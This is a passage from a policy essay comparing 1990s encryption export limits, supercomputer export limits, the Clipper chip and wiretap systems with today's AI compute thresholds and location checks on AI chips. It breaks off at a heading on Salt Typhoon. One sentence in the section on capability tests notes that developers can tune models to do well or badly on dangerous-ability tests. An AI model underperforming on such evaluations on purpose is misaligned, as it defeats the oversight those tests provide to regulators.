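Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) had already judged, in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, that 75-bit keys would protect a company against the best-funded attackers of the day. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every 18 months, or roughly 13 times in 20 years, and each doubling cancels one bit of key length. They rounded up to 14 extra bits and recommended at least 90 bits for any new system. Since longer keys cost almost nothing to use, the export limit was the main reason that weak products existed.

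Two months after the EFF test, the government relaxed its controls on 56-bit exports. Industry had pressed for this for years, so the tests were not the only cause. But they made the 40-bit and 56-bit limits hard to defend, because they proved that students and small organisations could now exploit the same weakness that let the intelligence agencies read messages.

### Export limits on supercomputers

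The government controlled exports of powerful computers in a similar way. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to sell machines above a set level to countries such as China, India and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. For civilian buyers in those countries, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996, 12,300 in July 1999 and 28,000 in August 2000. The Register (2001) reports that the Clinton administration had raised the limit to 85,000 by the time it left office. In January 2002, President Bush announced an increase to 190,000.

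Ordinary machines were overtaking the limits. In *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the limits with the chips then on sale. A single Motorola or AMD processor introduced that year exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which a military buyer in China still needed a licence. A computer with eight Intel Pentium processors exceeded the civilian limit of 7,000.

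A buyer could also connect many small computers into a cluster. By 2000, laboratories had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that the controls could not work as long as they applied only to individual machines. It added that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand.

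But the next increase went too far ahead of the market. The White House justified the limit of 190,000 by predicting that ten named companies would sell computers of that power by early 2002. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), the GAO reported that it had asked all ten, and only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study of foreign availability. Senior officials said they lacked the resources for such studies.

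The limit also no longer reflected how dangerous the computers were. Defense officials told the GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS because of the market and what they thought they could control, not because of what the computers could do. Machines at or below that level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A government report on nuclear weapons had concluded in 2001 that 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to Chinese designers. MTOPS was also an outdated unit that did not properly measure the performance of newer processors or clusters. By the GAO's count, the government had raised the limit nearly a thousandfold since 1993, in seven steps.

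### How fast a training threshold decays

Compute thresholds for AI models are what lawyers call a proxy. Dangerous abilities are hard to define, so legislators regulate something measurable that tends to accompany them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects cases in which such a rule stopped serving its purpose. In 1992, for example, Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, expecting digital tape to become the standard. The law did not count music on a computer's hard drive as a "digital musical recording", so a court ruled that it did not cover the first portable MP3 players, which copied songs from hard drives. Still, a proxy can be useful despite its errors. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but everyone knows what it requires.

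Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for a model's abilities over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, the original American reporting threshold, and the compute needed for it then falls by two-thirds each year. A developer would need 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^25, a tenth of the threshold, after about two years and a month. The developer would not have to report that last model under a 10^26 rule, even though it would have the same dangerous ability as the first.

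The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho puts the fall at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the older figure, this one includes the further training that developers do after a model's main training on text. The table applies Ho's range to the example.

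| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 years 4 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 2 years 1 month | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

Nobody knows the rate well. Estimating it requires knowing how much compute each model took, how capable it is and when it came out, but companies often keep the compute figures secret and the tests of ability become too easy within a few years, so few models can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the models that had reached a given level with the least compute so far. It found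 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the results were averaged, and MIRI expects about 20-fold for the following year. MIRI is a research institute that favours strict international limits on AI, which a faster rate makes more urgent. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low.

Who benefits from the savings also matters for a threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a group with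 few chips gains less, and acquires dangerous abilities later, than the average suggests. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

Distillation has the opposite effect, because it lets a small developer skip much of the work. Ho gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from, using 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation by itself only helps developers catch up to abilities that an existing model already has.

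*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how continued progress could force regulators to keep lowering the threshold, until dangerous models need so little compute that small, unmonitored clusters can train them. If one consumer chip were enough, controls on compute would probably become unworkable. At the speed assumed earlier, one Nvidia H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, a single H100 could train it in a year's run about four years from now if the compute required fell tenfold each year, or about eight years from now if it fell threefold. Those dates assume that the rate stays constant and that the savings work equally well at small scale, and the transformer experiments cast doubt on the second assumption.

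### Reasoning at run time and training at many sites

A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses when it answers. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and a user can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches duties to run-time compute. It suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but the effect is real. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a version that had extra training in reasoning and more time to reason. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent,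 for a little more compute.

Developers have since put more of their effort into this kind of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A rule based on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

One response is to count both training and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, so that a tenfold increase in either adds a fixed amount to the score. But a developer knows the training total when training ends, whereas users decide later how much run-time compute to use. The same model could fall below the threshold for a student and above it for a company with a thousand chips. A regulator could base the score on the most run-time compute that anyone might plausibly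 use, but would then have to guess how much users can afford.

The chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, which is easiest inside one building, but developers have found ways to link distant data centres by exchanging results less often. Splitting up the training this way doesn't affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold, because the threshold counts all the operations that went into the model, wherever the chips are. The supercomputer limits were weaker because they applied to each machine, so a buyer could lawfully assemble a cluster from exempt parts.

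A regulator loses visibility when a developer splits training across sites. If the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example were spread evenly over 20 sites, each would need about 1.25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and would perform 5 × 10^24 of the 10^26 operations. If different companies own the sites, none of them sees a training run above either threshold. Slow connections make such training less efficient and harder to manage, much as home-made clusters were in 2000. These drawbacks discourage it but do not rule it out.

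### Who bears the cost when a limit goes out of date

A key-length limit capped the strength of the encryption users could have. As computers improved, the permitted products became unsafe, which hurt the people who had obeyed the rule. They had reason to complain, and they could cite the date and price of a successful break in a code-breaking contest. A compute threshold determines which developers must answer questions, without capping what they can build, so when it goes out of date, a capable model escapes scrutiny. The developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know that the model exists.

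Officials could fix an outdated key-length limit by raising it, which pleased exporters but took some access away from the intelligence agencies. They must lower a compute threshold, however, to keep it tied to the same level of AI ability, and this brings more developers under the rule.

At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more models each year, because developers use more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order that set that threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold can thus become too strict for routine models and too lax for efficient ones.

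### Revision, capability tests and company-size tests

Most defenders of thresholds accept that they need updating. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and recommends that every rule include a way to change the number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office can move its threshold up or down. The yearly review that Sastry and colleagues recommend would keep pace reasonably well with a threefold yearly fall. With a tenfold fall, a threshold that was right on the day of one review would be ten times too high just before the next. A timetable fixed in advance would avoid the delay, but Ho's range is too wide for a legislator to know whether to halve the number each year or divide it by fifty.

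Lowering the limit often would soon bring small developers under regulation. Three tenfold reductions would take it from 10^26 to 10^23, which is within the budget of many organisations that pose no special danger. The supercomputer limits also suggest that revising a limit works only if the analysis is good. Seven revisions did not produce a sound limit, because officials relied on the companies they were regulating for facts about the market. AI regulators will depend on developers in the same way for facts about efficiency, unless they can run their own training experiments.

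Regulators could test for a dangerous ability directly instead of using training compute as a proxy. A rule could, for example, apply to any model that passes a test of attacking computer networks, however little compute it took to train. But a test needs a finished model, which someone may already have stolen or published, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and developers can tune a model to do well or badly on them. The result depends on how much run-time compute the tester allows, as the two scores of GPT-4o and o1 suggest. No agency can test every model, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but a small, efficient model could then escape the test just as it escapes the threshold.

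*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies rather than models. Ball points out that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models when they appeared, though they were clearly among the most capable. Companies are also more stable than their models, which developers change almost weekly. A rule for companies could cover every model a firm makes, including those it uses only internally, along with its security and research practices. It would also spare small firms that might eventually cross a fixed compute threshold but could not afford to comply.

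A company-size test misses small firms that catch up cheaply. Ball accepts this because he doubts that any system could now govern all AI development and wants to concentrate on the frontier, where new abilities appear first. How much the test would miss depends on whether performance at an ability has a ceiling, a distinction Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) draw in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Small models eventually come close to a ceiling, such as the 100 percent limit on an exam score, and the ability spreads widely. When there is no ceiling, as in a contest where the better attacker always wins, the richest developers can stay ahead. A rule for large companies would keep covering the leaders in abilities without a ceiling, but for abilities with one, it would cover all the leaders only until smaller firms caught up.

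## Security studies of key escrow and of location checks in AI chips

A government can also require manufacturers to build a control into the product. In the 1990s, the Clipper chip gave American investigators a way to decrypt telephone calls, but a researcher soon found that users could disable it. Several members of Congress now want advanced AI chips sold abroad to confirm their approximate location. Nvidia has compared built-in controls with Clipper. Supporters of location checks reply that locating a chip is very different from listening to a call.

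### How the Clipper chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, so trying them all would take about 17 million times as long. The secrecy was meant to stop people from building Skipjack phones without the escrow, but it also prevented most experts from checking the design. The government let five outside cryptographers examine it in 1993, and they saw no significant risk that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key.

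At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two parts, one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other for an office of the Treasury. Suppose the key is 1011. The first part is a random string, such as 0110. The second part has a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ, which gives 1101. Someone with both parts can compute the key, but for someone with only one part, all 16 keys remain possible.

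When Ann called Ben, their phones agreed on a new key for that call, and Ann's chip used it to encrypt her speech. The chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" containing its 32-bit serial number, a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering, and an 80-bit copy of the call key encrypted with Ann's unit key. Before sending the field, the chip encrypted all of it with another key, which all Clipper chips shared.

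An investigator who had recorded the call would use the shared key to read the serial number, show the two agencies his legal authority, and combine the parts of the unit key they gave him. He could then use the unit key to recover the call key and decrypt the conversation. The unit key never changed, so anyone who kept it could also decrypt other recorded calls from the same phone, including those made after the wiretap order had expired.

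### Blaze's finding and the end of Clipper

The escrow worked only if users could not remove or corrupt the access field. Ben's chip therefore would not decrypt a call if the field's checksum was wrong. The checksum was its only test, because without Ann's unit key the chip could not check whether the field contained the real call key.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the access field's checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so a meaningless field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. On the prototype Blaze tested, finding one that passed took about 42 minutes on average. The callers would then have had Skipjack's full protection, while an investigator would have had only a meaningless access field. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to more than five years, but the field's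 other contents left only 16 bits for it.

The flaw let users keep Clipper's strong encryption but escape the escrow, which was the government's reason for offering the encryption. It did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper calls. The NSA did not dispute the result, but replied that people who wanted to avoid escrow would choose simpler methods. This was probably true, since they could buy a different phone or encrypt their messages with other software first. But it also meant that Clipper would mostly give access to the calls of people who weren't trying to hide anything from the police.

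In a poll for *Time* and CNN in early 1994, before Blaze's finding became public, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip once the pollsters had described it. In July, about seven weeks after the finding came out, Vice President Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would explore escrow systems with unclassified ciphers and private key holders. His letter was also part of a bargain over a bill to relax export controls, so Blaze's paper was not the only reason for the retreat. The project was dead by 1996. The Justice Department had been the only significant buyer of Clipper phones, and weak sales would probably have ended the project even if the chip had used a longer checksum.

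When the government published Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, in 1998, cryptographers quickly found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. Clipper failed in its key escrow mechanism, which had been added for the government's benefit.

### Three expert reports on exceptional access

Officials kept asking for exceptional access in other forms, and many of the same cryptographers kept studying it. Abelson, Anderson, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* in 1997. Most of them also worked on *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), about access to encrypted phones and messages, and *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), about scanning files on people's phones.

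One of their main arguments is that giving the authorities access makes an encryption system more complex. Two people who want to talk privately need only agree on a key and delete it afterwards. If the authorities need access, someone must also store a usable copy, check that each request is genuine and deliver the key quickly. The American government wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, from a system that would have to serve thousands of police agencies and millions of users. The 1997 report concluded that nobody knew how to build such a system securely. By 2015, such access would also have conflicted with forward secrecy, a common safeguard in which software deletes each session's key so that a later theft cannot expose old messages.

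Stored keys also attract thieves. Without escrow, a spy who wants a thousand people's messages may have to break into a thousand devices, but with it the spy can concentrate on the one organisation that can unlock them all. Attackers have since broken into real interception systems. Splitting each key between two agencies, as Clipper did, makes theft harder, but the parts must still be combined whenever an investigator uses the key.

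Key escrow also creates problems of jurisdiction. A company that can unlock messages for the FBI can also unlock them for other governments, and may have to if it wants to sell in their countries. The 2015 report raises the questions of who would decide which governments deserve access, and what should happen when a user, a phone maker and a software developer are in three different countries. Clipper's designers avoided these problems by giving the keys to American agencies alone, which gave foreign customers a reason not to buy the chip.

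The 2021 report responded to Apple's plan to check photographs on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its online storage. The plan would have left the encryption intact. But the software would have searched the devices of people who were not suspected of anything, and they could not have checked what was on the list. A government could later have demanded that Apple use the same method to search for political material. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

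These reports are expert arguments based on experience of how complex systems fail. They do not measure how often an access system would be breached or how many crimes it would solve. The same small group wrote much of all three. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of Britain's GCHQ, objected in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018) that nobody can judge the security of access in general, only of a particular design.

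William Barr, then the US attorney general, gave the strongest official reply in a speech in July 2019. He said no product is perfectly secure, and companies already accept some risk for convenience. Phone makers, for example, hold central keys that let them install new software on every phone they have sold, and Barr knew of no case of someone defeating encryption by stealing such a key. He argued that if a product already protects against 99 percent of threats, reaching 99.5 percent may not be worth the crimes that police could no longer solve.

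The comparison with update keys rebuts the claim that any central key must end in disaster. But a company uses its update key only occasionally and guards it itself, whereas thousands of investigators would need an access system every day. Barr's argument also barely addresses foreign governments that would demand the same access.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key it stores, so that the server can tell which chip replied, and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious regulator could instead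 use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no network can exceed. The radius would then be 1,500 kilometres.

A chip licensed for Singapore but actually located in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, cannot answer a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, because the round trip by fibre takes at least 38. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore describes this timing method as harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise.

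Real connections are slower than light in a straight fibre because cables take detours and equipment needs time to pass on a signal. Every unexplained millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the radius. To place a chip within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of a landmark, the round trip must take no more than 0.8 milliseconds. For 20 miles, the limit is about 0.3 milliseconds. This accuracy requires a landmark near the data centre and a fast connection between them. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers 20 miles the best accuracy possible.

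A circle of that size can show which country a chip is in, unless a border runs through the circle, but not which building the chip is in or who is using it. Location checks can therefore catch chips smuggled across a border, but not chips rented to a forbidden customer. A critic in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

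A location check collects the chip's identity, the time and the length of the delay, without reading what the chip is computing or interfering with its work. Other proposed built-in controls would do one or the other. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training run. In 2024 the think tank RAND examined "offline licensing", in which a chip does a limited amount of work and then stops until it receives a new permit.

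| Control | What it provides to the authorities or the manufacturer | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The content of a suspect's calls | The content of calls from any phone whose key he obtained |
| Location check | The approximate position of each chip | A rough map of where advanced chips are |
| Usage monitoring | A record of the work a chip has done | Commercial secrets and, in some designs, users' data |
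| Remote disabling | The power to stop a chip | The power to stop many chips at once |

### CSET's assessment of viability and cost

In 2024 IAPS found it feasible and relatively cheap to add delay checks to chips through software alone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is more cautious and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise and his colleagues expect checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn that the methods have serious shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

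CSET judged each method by whether someone can verify its result, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily a regulator can repeat it. Delay checks did better than inventory software, video inspections, having owners mail in their chips for examination, and other electronic ways of locating a chip. Physical inspections also did well, but they become expensive as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore recommends using delay checks for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when a result looks suspicious.

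The checks also need an organisation to run them. A reply from Malaysia is useful only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be, and chips may change hands several times. CSET wants one body to track every chip's intended location, and suggests the Commerce Department's export bureau, the chip designers or an independent third party. It also wants an independent operator, certified by the bureau, to run the landmark servers, because companies that sell the chips have a conflict of interest. At first, companies would choose their own methods, and the bureau could make the best ones compulsory after a trial period.

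Most of the shortcomings arise because the system can do little about a missing reply. A chip may fail to reply because a smuggler has left it disconnected, but also because it has broken, its owner has switched it off, or it is in a secure facility with no internet connection. Someone then has to visit to find out why. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to reply in a month, inspectors would have 10,000 cases to investigate, although many might be in the same few buildings. The value of the checks therefore depends on how many inspectors the bureau can send.

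### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required companies like Nvidia to add location-checking technology to AI chips before exporting them.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking but published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature. China also had its own reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Still, a proposal in Congress was enough to raise doubts about an American product in a large market.

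A few days later, Nvidia published its comparison with Clipper in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, and that hackers would look for it. It likens a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It says that Clipper created central weaknesses and destroyed users' confidence, and that researchers found flaws through which "malicious parties" could tamper with the software. That last point misdescribes Blaze's finding, which was that users could evade the escrow. Nvidia's post is mostly about hidden access and kill switches, and it accepts optional software that customers control.

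The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill requires none of the things Nvidia fears. The group, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the law may not be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The group adds that Clipper needed special hardware, a secret cipher and access to private conversations, whereas a location check can be a software update that has a published design and reads no content. It also says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

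The quoted clause stops officials from using this law to demand a kill switch, but a company could still build one and a later law could require one. The group therefore overstates the clause in saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that the draft left slower processing and telemetry (automatic reports on a chip's operation) to a later feasibility study, so the bill leaves more intrusive monitoring undecided.

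The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies, which would notify officials only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who wants stricter enforcement, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This possibility weakens the assurance that only companies would hold the data.

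The committee's version does not require delay checks either. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some "chip security mechanism" for exports, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before scheduled visits, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced ones. If the department later chose stronger mechanisms, they might not become compulsory until about four years after the law took effect. Exporters would also have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still outside the forbidden countries, including when someone had tried to tamper with it.

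The chip industry also disputed whether tracking could work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

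Nvidia has since mostly settled whether location checks are feasible. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and prove where they are. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses signal delay together with data from the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its compliance programmes. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips will have to use the tool, and the tool's records will be available for government audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions the company has sold.

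Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In 2025, Nvidia had argued that customers should control such software. Using Fleet Intelligence is now a condition of doing business for some customers, so Nvidia has given up the part of its argument that applied to location checks, but it has not accepted kill switches.

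On the same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill. It has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law unless negotiators remove it. According to Faisal, the act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

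### Which objections to Clipper apply to location checks

The strongest objection to Clipper was that the government, or anyone who stole the keys, could read private conversations. A location check based on message delay gives nobody that ability. The complexity argument is also weaker for location checks, because modern AI chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a distant server, and the check adds only a timed message and a list of landmarks. The extra software could still contain mistakes, and a data centre has to let it communicate with the outside, which some operators avoid for good reason.

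A central register of chip owners and how many chips they have would be a target for spies. It would be useful to a competitor or a hostile army, even though large data centres are hard to hide. CSET's plan for one body to track every chip makes the system easier to run, but it also makes the register more valuable to a thief. An intruder would still get far less than from a store of decryption keys, and regulators could limit the damage by deleting old records.

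Jurisdiction is a more serious problem. A Malaysian data centre would have to send information about its own equipment to an American company, and perhaps to an American agency. Other governments could impose similar conditions on their own exports or demand a copy of the data. China questioned Nvidia before Congress had required anything, so publishing the software would not reassure everyone. For now, the American requirement is easier to enforce than Clipper was, because foreign customers could easily avoid Clipper but have few other suppliers for the best AI chips.

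Blaze's finding raises the question of whether smugglers could defeat location checks. The Action Fund describes the software as under the control of the chip's owner, which is good for privacy but less reassuring when the owner is a smuggler. A smuggler has physical access to the chip, plenty of time, and a strong incentive to fake a reply. The scheme depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, so independent researchers should attack the design, as Blaze did with a Clipper prototype, before a government relies on it. Location checks do have one advantage, because a disconnected AI chip stops replying and draws attention, whereas a false Clipper access field looked normal until an investigator tried to use it.

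### Usage monitoring and remote disabling

Monitoring what a chip does raises more of the objections made to Clipper. The Action Fund itself notes that data on power use, which operators already collect, could reveal when a company is training a model. A counter that records only the number of operations would reveal little else. But a monitor that inspects the model or data in a chip's memory could also read the questions people ask an AI system, since the chips used for training also answer those questions, and this would amount to exceptional access.

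The 2021 report on phone scanning is the closest guide here. Once monitoring software is on every chip, officials can change what it looks for without touching the hardware, and the owner may be unable to tell. A regulator who starts by looking for very large training runs might later look for models trained for a disfavoured purpose. Shavit's proposal reduces this risk by storing fingerprints that an inspector cannot use to reconstruct the model, and by using them only in inspections the owner knows about. This is much less certain to work in practice than a delay check.

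Remote disabling does not involve reading data, so the privacy objection to Clipper mostly does not apply. The objection about concentrated targets is stronger than it was for Clipper. A thief with one Clipper unit key could listen to one phone, while someone who gained control of a disabling system might shut down data centres in many countries on the same day. Foreign customers would also need the US government's permission to keep using machines they had paid for, which is a much greater demand than reporting where the machines are. Nvidia's argument is strong on this point, though the Chip Security Act does not require remote disabling.

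Other legislation might require chips to have a licence to run. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned to combine tracking with a rule to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, and he said in November 2026 that he would propose licences for operating advanced chips in the new year. Licensing is attractive because it would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas a location check only gives investigators a lead. But designers would have to decide what a chip should do when no new licence arrives. If it stops, a network failure could shut down honest users, but if it keeps running, a smuggler could avoid the control by disconnecting it. Longer licences, such as RAND's offline licences, would protect honest users during a network failure, but a smuggler could use the chip until the licence ran out.

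## Interception systems and weakened encryption after they were put into use

Few people bought Clipper phones, so experts' warnings about exceptional access remained predictions in that case. But American law also required telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap, and export rules led manufacturers to put weak ciphers into browsers, mobile phones and police radios. Millions of people relied on these systems, in some cases for decades, and intruders or researchers eventually compromised several of them.

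### The wiretap law of 1994

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. It requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can tap a customer's line. The company must be able to isolate that customer's calls, copy them to the police as they happen, and supply the phone numbers of the other parties, without exposing anyone else's calls. A company employee has to switch the tap on. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment.

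CALEA requires less than Clipper did. A company does not have to decrypt a call unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The act also exempted "information services" such as e-mail. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary numbers, because these were replacing much of the old network. The FCC did not need a new vote in Congress to do this. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one, and the companies had to comply by May 2007. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp remain outside the law.

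### The Athens phone taps

In Greece, intruders used similar equipment to tap the phones of 106 Vodafone customers from just before the Olympic Games in August 2004 until March 2005, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*. The targets included the prime minister, senior military officers, human rights activists and journalists. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), a technical study by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, also lists the defence and foreign ministers and the Greek member of the European Commission.

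Vodafone's exchanges, the computers that connect calls, came from the Swedish company Ericsson and could copy a conversation to a second line. An operator's staff normally enter each warrant in a separate program, which controls this feature and records every tap. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that parts of the feature came preinstalled, but operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the equipment and passwords to activate it. Vodafone had not bought them.

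The intruders planted 6,500 lines of their own code, which investigators eventually found in four exchanges. The Register's *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal* (2007) reports that the code switched on the copying feature directly and sent the calls to 14 prepaid phones. Vodafone did not have the control program, so it had no list of authorised taps to check against its exchanges' activity. It found the code only after asking Ericsson why some text messages were not arriving. In what The Register calls a bungled investigation, Vodafone then removed the code instead of monitoring it, and erased logs that might have identified the culprits. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million and Ericsson €7.36 million.

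The intruders had to get into the exchanges' software by some route other than the interception feature, and had to know a programming language that few people use. Once inside, they could use the feature to copy calls instead of writing their own system. Spinellis writes that the hidden program "took advantage of the exchange's lawful interception capability". Matt Blaze, who had found Clipper's flaw, argued in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* that such features become inviting targets.

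### Salt Typhoon

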